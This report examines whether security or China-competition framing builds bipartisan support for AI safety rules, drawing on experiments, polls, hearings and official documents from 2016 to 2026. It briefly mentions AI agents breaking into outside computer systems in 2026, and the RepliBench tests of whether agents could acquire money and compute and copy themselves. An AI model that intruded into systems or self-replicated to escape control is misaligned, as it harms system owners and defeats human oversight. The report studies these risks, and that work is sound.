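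#### Speeches and approval ratings

For the speeches, Myrick used 71 security crises that 30 countries had triggered for the United States between 1873 and 2015. She trained computer models to guess speakers' party from what they said about one of those countries. The more often the best model beat chance, the more differently Republicans and Democrats were talking about the country. Speeches gave her far more material than votes would have. From 2000 to 2015, members of Congress voted only 18 times on matters related to North Korea but mentioned it in 4,468 speeches.

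Crises did not consistently bring the parties' language closer together. The estimated effects were small, between 0.04 and 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much something typically varies). Limiting the analysis to the gravest crises did not change this. The parties used to sound more alike during a crisis, but that pattern has disappeared, and recent crises may have divided them slightly. This trend is uncertain because it depends on a handful of crises before 1940.

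One weakness of this test is that it compares whole sessions of Congress. If the parties agreed for two months after a crisis and then divided again, the session's average would barely change. But two months can be enough to pass a bill that is already written.

Myrick matched crises with 1,457 Gallup surveys from 1953 to 2012 and measured the gap in presidential approval between the president's party and the other party. During a crisis the gap narrowed by about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. By the next survey, usually a week or two later, half of that effect had disappeared, and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects lasted somewhat longer when crises led to military violence. Polarization in Congress mattered much more than crises did. When it was one standard deviation higher, the approval gap was 0.75 standard deviations wider.

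This supports Transformer's advice to draft rules before an incident happens, since the parties may not stay united for long after one. The evidence is indirect, though, because a Democrat who thinks better of a Republican president for two weeks has not necessarily agreed to regulation.

#### Who delivers the warning

Myrick ran a survey experiment with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth went straight to the questions. The others first read a summary of a real US intelligence assessment, which said that China was expanding its military and economic influence, was stealing information, and could disrupt American power grids and gas pipelines with cyberattacks. Half of the readers were told that the report came from non-partisan experts. The other half were told that it came from the Trump administration and saw a picture of the president. Some versions also warned of an ideological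 battle over democracy and human rights.

The source of the warning had a large effect on the gap between the parties. Without any report, Republicans saw China as more of a threat than Democrats did. When experts gave the warning, that gap shrank to about a third of its size. When the Trump administration gave it, the gap was twice as large as with no report, because Republicans became more alarmed and Democrats did not.

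Agreement about the danger did not extend to the response. Readers of the reports were more willing to accept military force against China, but the experts' version did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer on that question. The Trump version widened the gap by about nine percentage points, roughly doubling it. Senators presented with a security frame could likewise agree about hackers but still disagree about mandatory testing.

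Myrick also asked people to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, and compared how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one. The warnings about China reduced this difference by only one to three points, which could have been chance. Adding the ideological battle to the warnings did not help reduce it.

The lesson for advocates is to let a non-partisan expert make the security argument. However, experts are harder to keep non-partisan once the parties are in dispute over an issue, and advocates cannot stop a president from taking up the same argument.

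#### A repeat of the experiment in 2023

Yeung and Xu, in *Do External Threats Increase Bipartisanship in the United States?*, ran a similar experiment in September 2023, when Joe Biden was president. They surveyed 4,006 adults and analysed the 3,335 who identified as Democrats or Republicans. One group read no warning, while the rest read one from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or non-partisan experts. Those who read a warning had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

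The warning had three parts: China was building a military to offset American superiority; it was using its intelligence services to steal information and had become the top threat to US technological competitiveness; and it was using subsidies and trade policy to favour its own firms. This combined the security and competition frames used for AI. Participants then rated four policies on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support.

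The following changes in support within each party are sums of coefficients from Yeung and Xu's regression, which adjusts for characteristics such as age and ideology. They are in points on that scale and compare people who read a warning with people of the same party who read none.

| Policy | Biden's warning: Republicans / Democrats | Trump's warning: Republicans / Democrats | Experts' warning: Republicans / Democrats |
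|---|---|---|---|
| Expand military spending | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.03 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| Restrict scientific exchange with China | 0.05 / 0.29 | 0.13 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.24 |
| Reduce trade with China | 0.06 / 0.18 | 0.21 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.28 |
| Subsidize US firms in strategic industries | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.19 / 0.34 |

Each number has a margin of error of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points, so the small ones are weak evidence individually, but all 24 are positive. Both parties became more hawkish to a roughly similar degree, and neither Democrats who heard the warning from Trump nor Republicans who heard it from Biden rejected the policies.

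Because the parties moved in parallel, the gap between them generally stayed the same. Without a warning, Republicans supported military spending and limits on trade and scientific exchange more than Democrats did, and in most cases this was still true after a warning. The only statistically significant exception was Biden's warning, which brought Democrats closer to Republicans on scientific exchange. Yeung and Xu also measured dislike of the other party in four ways: ratings from 0 to 100, trust, views of its supporters' character, and comfort with having them as friends, neighbours or in-laws. None of the warnings reduced dislike on any of these measures.

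A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate can still gain them if support rises equally in both parties and the gap between them stays the same. Yeung and Xu's result is therefore encouraging for advocates of limits on exchange with China, even though it counts against the hope of greater unity.

The experiment is less encouraging for rules on American developers. Support rose most, on average, for subsidies to American firms. The warning had mentioned Chinese subsidies, which makes American subsidies an obvious response, and the differences between policies may be partly due to chance. But the result is consistent with the worry that people who think about a race with China will want to help American companies rather than slow them down. Yeung and Xu did not ask about any policy that would restrict those companies, so their experiment does not show how the warning would have affected support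 for testing.

#### Why the two experiments disagree

Myrick found that a partisan messenger drove the parties apart, but Yeung and Xu did not. They attribute the difference to Republicans and Democrats having come to agree about China in the meantime. In both parties, participants who had read no warning were more worried about China in 2023 than in 2019. One strong Democrat in the later experiment wrote that they trusted little from the Trump administration but found this report credible.

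Lin and Ralston (2026) question whether this "China consensus" exists, and ask who in the United States finds China threatening and to what degree. If the agreement is shallow, a partisan messenger could easily cause a backlash again.

Differences in method may also explain part of the disagreement. Myrick's main policy question was about using military force, a far more drastic step than limiting trade. She described a sitting president's administration to her participants, while Trump was out of office when Yeung and Xu ran their experiment. They also replaced her warning about cyberattacks on power grids with the one about subsidies.

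If Yeung and Xu are right, the result should not carry over easily to AI. A partisan warning about China was safe in 2023 because both sides already believed it. There is no comparable agreement that frontier models are dangerous, since the president calls warnings about AI a hoax.

#### Vivid threats and agreement among politicians

Both of those experiments used fairly dry summaries of intelligence reports. In *Us And Them*, Schwartz and Tierney (2025) tested whether a more vivid description of the threat, with more detail, more emotional language, and images, would reduce polarization more effectively. In a series of preregistered experiments, the vivid description did not reduce polarization on its own, but it did when participants also learned that policymakers in both parties agreed on how serious the threat from China was.

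A foreign threat can make the American public less polarized once politicians of both parties agree about the danger. This is a problem for advocates who hope to use the threat to create that agreement in a divided Congress. Invoking a foreign threat looks more useful for building public support behind leaders who already agree than for persuading leaders who don't.

Schwartz and Tierney also found that the combination that reduced polarization made people more willing to violate norms on the use of force against China, as securitization theory would predict. Using the China threat to pass an AI testing law may also make it easier for a government to win approval for much more dangerous policies.

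### Effects on attitudes to Asian Americans

Warnings about China can also change how Americans see people at home. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a Stanford University study, combined a survey and a registered experiment with an analysis of CNN and Fox News transcripts from 2010 to 2020. Both channels increasingly portrayed China as a threat. Fox more often described threats to the United States, while CNN more often described threats to other countries and international institutions.

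In the Stanford research, such stories increased both support for hawkish policies and resentment of Asian Americans, especially among Republicans. These effects occurred whether the story described a threat to the United States or to another country. Advocates therefore cannot avoid the problem by talking about danger to Taiwan or to global institutions instead of danger to Americans.

Ralston likewise writes that a heightened sense of geopolitical threat has produced hostility to Asian Americans. He cites the scholars Michael Brenes and Van Jackson, who argue that every gesture towards "outcompeting China" unintentionally strengthens ethnic nationalism.

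In The Diplomat's *Collateral Damage* (2025), researchers describe their hiring experiments, which tested whether these attitudes affect decisions about individuals. About 2,000 Americans read several short news stories, the last on a randomly chosen topic about China, such as espionage, economic rivalry or the regulation of religion. They then rated 18 fictitious US-born applicants for jobs as a marketing analyst, an IT specialist at a government contractor or a history teacher.

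Stories about Chinese espionage led participants to rate Chinese American applicants lower on qualities such as friendliness and trustworthiness. The effect appeared for the marketing and IT jobs, where an employer might worry about secrets, but not for the teaching job. Russian American applicants also received lower ratings. Stories about China's domestic policies had no such effect. The researchers describe the bias as limited in size and scope.

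These findings suggest that the content of a warning matters. An advocate can warn that criminals or foreign states could misuse a frontier model without mentioning Chinese spies. But the risk of model theft is one of the strongest security arguments for AI rules, and it closely resembles the espionage stories. It also concerns the kind of workplace where the bias appeared, and AI companies employ many people of Chinese descent. None of the experiments used a story about stolen models, so the size of its effect is unknown.

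### Newer surveys and the missing test

Surveys about AI rules have become much more common since 2021, but the newer ones still do not compare a China or security frame with another frame for the same AI bill. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a related conjoint experiment in seven countries, including the United States and China. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. On average, participants preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, gave authority to governments rather than private bodies, and applied internationally rather than nationally.

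This shows an advocate which rules people like, but not which arguments would increase their support for a given rule. People modestly preferred international over national rules for AI in workplaces and policing, and this preference was stronger for military AI. Thinking of AI as a military technology may lead people to want agreements between countries, which the competition frame does little to encourage. However, an article about military AI is different from an argument about beating China, and the researchers tested neither.

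AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports on eight ways of asking 1,007 likely US voters about federal oversight of AI in 2026. Support was lowest, at 59 percent, for national-security testing of the most capable models, and highest, at 78 percent, for the most popular version. This gap can't be attributed to the security frame alone, because the questions differed in their proposals and the alternatives they offered as well as their wording. A voter who prefers a mandatory safety standard to no regulation may be judging the standard and not the word "safety". The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 adults judge arguments for and against AI rules in 2025, but it did not assign different frames to comparable groups, so its results don't isolate the effect of framing either.

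The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran a better test inside a southern state legislature, which he describes in Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He worked for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, and met with about 75 of them. He had prepared briefings on 16 real bills and chose four at random for each legislator. He could then measure whether the information changed legislators' positions by comparing those he had briefed on a bill with those he hadn't.

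A researcher could do the same with frames. Every legislator would receive a briefing on the same AI bill, with identical facts about its duties and costs. Some briefings would stress cyberattacks and stolen models, others accidents and loss of control, and others the lead over China. Half of the legislators in each group would also hear the opponents' reply that the bill would help China win. That would test whether the security frame still works when legislators hear a counterargument, which none of the experiments on AI or China described here has tested. The researcher could then record which legislators sponsored the bill and which voted for it.

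Even this experiment could easily miss the effects that matter most in a close vote. With Zelizer's numbers, 75 legislators and four briefings each, it would include about 300 briefings. If half of them used a security frame and half a safety frame, and about half of the legislators supported the bills, the margin of error on the difference would be around 11 percentage points. In the worked example above, the security frame won a net eight votes out of 100. A researcher would need many more legislators, probably from several states, to tell an effect of that size from chance.

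## Opinion polls on safety and the lead over China

American polls from 2024 to 2026 suggest that most voters don't turn against AI rules on hearing that the rules might help China. Majorities want the United States to lead in AI and also want safety rules, and when pollsters make people choose, more of them choose the rules. Advocates may therefore not need the competition frame to persuade most voters, although polls can't isolate the effect of a frame.

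### Support for an American lead

*What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, conducted from June 22 to 28, 2026. Pew asked how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. It was extremely or very important to 43 percent of respondents, somewhat important to 34 percent, and not too or not at all important to 22 percent. Among Republicans, 54 percent chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56 percent of people aged 65 and over choosing one of those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

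The public looks keener on US AI leadership in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), based on a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. They rated the importance of US leadership from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. About 37 percent gave it a 10, and 72 percent gave it at least a 6. Their ratings of concern about China becoming the leader were almost identical, at 38 and 72 percent.

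Much of the difference between the two surveys comes from which answers the researchers counted as support. If Pew had counted "somewhat important," it could have reported 77 percent. Someone who gave RAND a 6 and someone who told Pew "somewhat important" may hold much the same opinion.

RAND also found that people who knew more about AI products considered it more important for America to lead, but were no more worried about China leading. It concluded that the worry comes from general views about rivalry with China. A politician who warns that China will win the AI race may therefore be appealing to feelings that have little to do with AI.

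### Choosing between the lead and the rules

Support for AI rules is very high when pollsters mention no drawback. In a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in technology, Gallup found that 97 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security. They disagreed about who should write them. People could choose both options, and 54 percent wanted the government to do it while 53 percent wanted companies to agree on a shared set. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens early that year, and 65 percent, including majorities of both parties, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

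*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes two surveys by the polling company Change Research that asked whether people would want stricter AI rules even if that might mean giving up the lead in AI to China. In the later survey, of 2,702 registered voters between April 3 and 7, 2026, a majority said they would. Republicans were less favourable to regulation than Democrats and independents, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even with that trade-off.

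Change Research had asked 2,299 registered voters a similar question in March 2025. A majority in each party then preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. The 2025 question did not mention losing the lead to China, so the two surveys can't show whether Republicans changed their minds in between. Overall, a majority of voters favored stricter rules with either wording.

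The AI Policy Institute polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 50 percent wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tough testing, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

The margin varies greatly between pollsters. The table gives four forced-choice questions, two of which set rules against speed or innovation without mentioning China. The last column excludes people who were unsure or did not answer.

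| Poll | Answer favouring rules | Opposing answer | Result (%) | Share for rules among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute in TIME, June 2024 | Use the US advantage to enforce safety limits on powerful AI everywhere | Build powerful AI fast to outpace China | 50–23 | 68% |
| Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict rules that might let China lead are the bigger risk | 43–33 | 57% |
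| Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Fox News, May 2026 | Protect the public | Promote innovation | 80–19 | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), June 2026 | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | Avoid new review requirements and help companies develop AI quickly | 69–19 | 78% |

The gaps between parties are modest in the polls that report them. In the Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 83 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans put protecting the public first. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, 74 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans preferred the review.

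### Why majorities want both

These results are compatible because a voter can support both the lead and the rules. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked the same people two questions. On priorities, 71 percent chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. On the other question, 69 percent preferred safety review to a focus on rapid development. Since the two majorities add up to 140 percent, at least 40 percent of the sample must have chosen both. This pattern fits GovAI's earlier survey, which found almost no correlation between wanting to invest against China and wanting to cooperate with it.

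Many of these voters may think that protecting the lead means restricting what China can get. In the same poll, 64 percent supported export controls on AI software and hardware, including 72 percent of Republicans and 61 percent of Democrats. A person can support these controls and also want American companies to test their models. For politicians who warn that regulation will lose the race, protecting the lead means that American companies should move faster.

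People also feel less strongly about the lead than the headline figures suggest. In Pew's poll, 43 percent of adults said it was extremely or very important. Even if all of them would give up safety rules to keep the lead, a majority would still favor the rules if everyone else preferred them. It is therefore possible for a majority to consider the lead at least somewhat important while a different majority opposes giving up safety rules for it.

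Few Americans believe their country leads China in AI. Pew found that 12 percent thought the United States was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent thought China was, 18 percent considered them equal, and a third weren't sure. Voters who think China is already ahead may see little to give up when a pollster asks about ceding the lead, or they may conclude that the United States has to hurry. These surveys can't show which reaction is more common, because Pew and Change Research questioned different people.

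### How wording and sponsors move the numbers

The question that made the strongest case against rules produced the closest result in the table. Napolitan News Service asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to regulate AI companies lightly or to adopt "strict government regulations" that could hand the lead to a country such as China. Regulation was favored by ten points, with nearly a quarter of respondents unsure. That margin is too large to be chance, but it is far smaller than the 61-point margin Fox News found with a question that did not mention China.

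That drop gives some idea of what opponents can gain by bringing up China, but it probably exaggerates the effect. Napolitan also called the rules "strict" and asked people to compare risks, whereas Fox News asked about priorities. "Protecting the public" is also a very easy phrase to agree with.

The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path in AI development, also worded the options in ways that favored the cautious answer. In another of its 2024 questions, it described the "careful controlled approach" as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, and the alternative as moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of respondents in each party chose caution. The 2026 question likewise linked safety review to preventing cyberattacks and bioweapons, and the other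 option to staying ahead of "foreign competitors". In effect, the institute asked people to choose between security and competition, and they strongly preferred security. An opponent of regulation would have written the two options differently, so this is only modest evidence that the security frame would hold up in a real debate.

The institute's 2026 figures also give a reason to doubt that Republican voters need to hear the words "national security" to support AI rules. Testing focused on national security risks was supported by 65 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats, while 72 percent of both supported a bill requiring safety tests before release. The two questions differed in more than the label, and the one about the bill also mentioned bad actors and adversaries. But the proposal with the more explicit security label did no better among Republicans, and the parties' support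 for it differed by nine points.

Republican voters respond well to security reasons for AI rules when a pollster presents the danger as a fact. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, asked 750 of them about a case where national security experts had determined that a new AI system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat (*National Tracking Poll #2605066*, 2026). About 81 percent said the government should have the authority to delay the system's release. In practice, a developer would dispute the experts' finding, and the argument would be about whether the threat was serious.

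The same May 2026 poll found that 77 percent of Republicans would support President Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. A Fox News poll that month found that about six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act independently on AI regulation rather than coordinate with other countries. Trump's name probably explains part of the difference, since Republicans trust him to bargain with a rival more than they trust international coordination.

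Interest groups have also paid for polls that compare the popularity of separate opinions. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026), published by Semafor in March 2026, reported a poll sponsored by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations whose members fear that AI will take their work. Guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. This is weaker evidence than a forced choice, because people can agree with both, or like guardrails slightly more, without saying what to do when the two conflict. Respondents could also have understood "guardrails" in many different ways.

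Sponsorship doesn't explain the general preference for rules, however. Fox News is not an advocacy group for AI regulation, and Gallup's partner exists to promote American competitiveness. Yet 80 percent of respondents to Gallup's survey wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) reports that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans held this view.

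#### A test of rival messages

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, compared arguments that public figures have made. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has warned against federal preemption of state AI laws. They showed respondents five quotations in random order, without the speakers' names.

Pope Leo XIV's call for AI builders to "cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work" drew the most agreement, at 60 percent. Senator Josh Hawley's charge that AI is "against the working man, his liberty and his worth" came second, at 44 percent. A passage on scientific progress by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew 38 percent agreement. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, that the country must "do everything we can to help our companies win" and cut red tape,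 while 21 percent disagreed. Thirty-two percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and almost as many disagreed.

Of the five quotations, the Pope's is the closest to an ethics frame, so voters clearly don't dislike moral language about AI. But it is easy to agree that engineers should have a conscience, and the Pope's sentence included no proposal for a law. Sacks talked of winning without naming China, and he called for deregulation in the same passage. None of the five quotations included a warning about hackers or stolen models. Toscano and Stone therefore learned which quotations voters liked, but not which frame would help a particular rule.

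### How much voters care

Lawmakers can ignore a preference that doesn't affect how people vote. In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 midterms, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, as Hendrix reported in *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (2026). But the question bundled AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run it. According to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), voters' main concern about data centres is that they could raise electricity prices. The 56 percent figure doesn't separate voters angry about electricity bills from those afraid of losing control of a frontier model.

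An issue can also be a major factor for many voters without being their top concern or changing their vote. Reason notes that only 3 percent of voters in an October NBC poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

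Data centres also divide the parties in Congress more than other AI issues do. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On safety, regulation and national security, the party averages were close. An advocate who treats the exit poll as a mandate for AI safety rules risks tying those rules to the one AI issue that separates the parties in Congress.

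Part of the opposition to data centres may be a demand for AI rules that voters have few other ways to express. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 57 percent of voters would ban new data centres in their community if the alternative was to allow them with no AI rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative was to allow them with AI guardrails. Those guardrails included job protections such as retraining, however, so the 19-point fall can't be attributed to safety alone.

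### Persuading elites

If voters in both parties already prefer safety rules, advocates don't need the competition frame to persuade them. Advocates might still need it to persuade officials and lawmakers, who can block a popular rule, particularly if the voters who like it care more about prices.

Policymakers find China more threatening than the public does. For *The Elusive Consensus* (2026), Lin and Ralston surveyed 1,931 members of the public and 1,270 foreign policy experts in December 2022. The experts included 255 policymakers who had served under George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump in his first term, along with think tank researchers and academics. All respondents rated, from 0 to 6, the threat they saw to US interests from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and other infrastructure abroad.

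The policymakers' average was 0.82 to 1.07 points higher than those of the researchers, academics and public, who were closer to neutral. Republicans were more worried than Democrats in every group, but the gap was much smaller among the public (0.28 points) than among policymakers (1.05 points). Lin and Ralston conclude that the American consensus on China is overstated, both between parties and between leaders and the public.

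For advocates, this makes the competition frame more promising in Washington than with the public, and more so with Republican officials than with Democratic ones. It is less useful for building a bipartisan majority, because the party gap was widest among the people the frame is supposed to bring together. Yeung and Xu's finding that the parties had come to agree about China came from a survey of the public, the group in which Lin and Ralston also found the smallest gap.

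The survey is a limited guide to AI. It took place just after ChatGPT's release and asked about infrastructure. The policymakers it surveyed were officials from past administrations, not members of Congress deciding on a bill.

A survey of security specialists suggests that some elites would listen to a safety argument too. The Institute for Security and Technology collected the answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A majority judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership, according to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, supported the survey. The 111 respondents can't represent the whole profession,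 but advocates might have expected them to put the race first.

A survey of senior congressional staff suggests a different reason to use the security frame. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) asked staffers to name the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Six percent named AI and data centres, while 23 percent named national security and foreign policy (29 percent of Republicans and 16 percent of Democrats). A staffer who thinks voters don't care about AI may pay more attention to an AI bill if it is presented as a national security bill. The exit polls and the change of majority in Congress may since have raised AI's standing as an issue in its own right.

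Advocates could also try to persuade lawmakers by showing them what their voters want. Toscano and Stone randomly varied the party and AI position of a hypothetical congressional candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters were more likely to support a candidate who would make AI companies liable for harms to children. In the states Trump won most heavily, Republican candidates lost support by backing preemption. Toscano and Stone warn that what people say about how they would vote deserves "a grain of salt". It is also easier to win support for child safety than for testing frontier models. Still, a Republican lawmaker from one of those states would have an electoral reason to support some AI rules, even without an argument about China.

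## Speeches, hearings and official documents, 2016 to 2026

Competition with China became a more common theme in official language about AI between 2016 and 2026, but it did not steadily replace other themes. By the end of 2019, members of Congress were tweeting about AI ethics roughly twice as often as about competition with China. The race with China came to dominate official language in 2025, but warnings about safety returned in 2026 after AI agents broke into outside computer systems.

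### Tweets from Congress, 2017 to 2019

Schiff's count of how members of Congress frame AI, which covers January 2017 to December 2019, is still the best. He searched members' tweets about AI for keywords typical of the ethics, competition and innovation frames, and did the same with public tweets tagged #AI and New York Times articles. The innovation frame presents AI as a source of economic growth.

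| Source | Items about AI | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress on Twitter | 1,477 | 413 (28%) | 417 (28%) | 187 (13%) |
| Public on Twitter | 4,895,518 | 242,804 (5%) | 925,642 (19%) | 189,640 (4%) |
| New York Times | 5,773 | 3,921 (68%) | 5,170 (90%) | 3,957 (69%) |

An item can count under several frames or none. The newspaper's percentages are high partly because a long article is more likely to contain a keyword than a tweet is, so comparing frames within a row is safer than comparing rows.

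In early 2017 almost none of Congress's tweets about AI used the ethics or competition frame. By late 2019 about half used the ethics frame, more than used the innovation frame, and about a quarter used the competition frame. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had already opened a hearing in autumn 2016 by warning that ceding leadership in AI to China and Russia could have "grave implications for national security", Roll Call later reported.

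Schiff also asked whether the public influenced what Congress wrote about. Simply comparing the two trends would be misleading, because interest in AI was growing everywhere. He therefore used a statistical model called ARIMA, which accounts for the trend and for the tendency of one week to resemble the last, to test whether members tweeted more about AI in the weeks when the public did. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted 1.49 more tweets than its weekly average of 6.66, an increase of 22 percent. The increase was 20 percent for innovation messages. It was 13 percent for ethics, which could easily be chance, and only 4 percent for competition.

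Congress therefore seems to have adopted the competition frame without much influence from the public. Schiff suggests that members may have been listening to military and foreign policy experts instead. But members posted fewer than one competition tweet a week on average, so the test could easily have missed a real influence. People who tag their messages #AI are also probably more interested in technology than most voters. And this model compares messages from the same week, so a big news story could have prompted both groups to post. Schiff also ran a second model, vector autoregression, which uses earlier weeks to predict later ones. He concludes from the two models that the public leads Congress on AI in general and on its economic side, but has no special influence on ethics.

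As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar count for Congress covering the years since ChatGPT's release. The evidence for those years comes mostly from individual hearings and documents, which people tend to pick because they are striking.

### The Senate's oversight hearings

In 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, a Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI oversight. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped the statements in 15 hours of recordings by theme. She found that technology executives promoted three beliefs, which senators often repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. She calls the last belief AI nationalism, adapting a phrase that the investor Ian Hogarth coined in 2018.

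Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach and contrasted it with America's market-driven one. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia asked them to weigh concerns about national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Chris Coons, a Democratic senator, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted to promote AI that strengthens democracy.

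Leach argues that nationalist language about AI shuts out criticism of the industry. Her quotations support this better for the executives than for the senators. Coons could have made the remark she quotes and still voted for strict rules. Senator Richard Blumenthal said he didn't expect a pause in AI development and compared the industry to a gold rush, but he later sponsored the testing bill with Josh Hawley. Leach, who is openly critical of the industry, doesn't report how often each theme came up, so her analysis shows that AI nationalism was present at the hearings but not that it prevailed over other arguments.

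Safety arguments were also prominent at these hearings. At the first, in May 2023, senators and witnesses discussed licences and audits for AI developers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to regulate, according to R Street Institute. At the second hearing, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security within two to three years. He also made the competition argument that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries, as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes.

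### The decline of safety language in 2025

In May 2025 Altman told senators at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race" that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies release AI products. R Street contrasts this hearing with one in May 2023 to show how far the mood in Congress had shifted, but some of the contrast comes from the choice of venue. A subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal held the 2023 hearing, while the Commerce Committee held the 2025 hearing under Cruz, who had been making the argument about China since 2016. Republicans had won the Senate between the two hearings.

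The White House changed its language more thoroughly. President Joe Biden's 2023 order had concerned the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Three days after revoking that order, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The new order uses the word "safe" only in citing the title of Biden's order, and it does not mention China. Trump also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy.

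"I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that February, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He said he had come to talk about opportunity, but he still raised security, warning that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spy services. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

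The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025, with "Winning the Race" on its cover. It used the competition frame to argue for deregulation, reasoning that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and that American companies must therefore be free of "bureaucratic red tape". Even so, Trump angered national security experts at about the same time by letting Nvidia resume sales of certain chips to China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

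Samm Sacks of New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained that its first line, which describes a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single anecdote, but one country's framing could plausibly weaken support for rules in another in this way.

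### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to eWeek.

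Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the decision to Britain's refusal that week to sign a summit statement on inclusive and ethical AI, and described the government as turning towards innovation without regulation. Hogarth, who by then chaired the institute, said it had focused on security "from the start", according to Sims.

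The AI Security Institute's later work mostly supports Hogarth. In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether an AI agent could obtain money and computers and copy itself onto them. These tests address loss of control, the central concern of the safety frame. The institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and does not limit those risks to crime or hostile states. However, the government did add a team on criminal misuse when it renamed the institute.

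The US institute also kept testing models after it became CAISI in June 2025. That September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which included a test of how readily they obeyed malicious requests. A safety institute could have run the same test, but the competition frame shows in CAISI's decision to compare Chinese models with American ones and stress where the Chinese models did worse.

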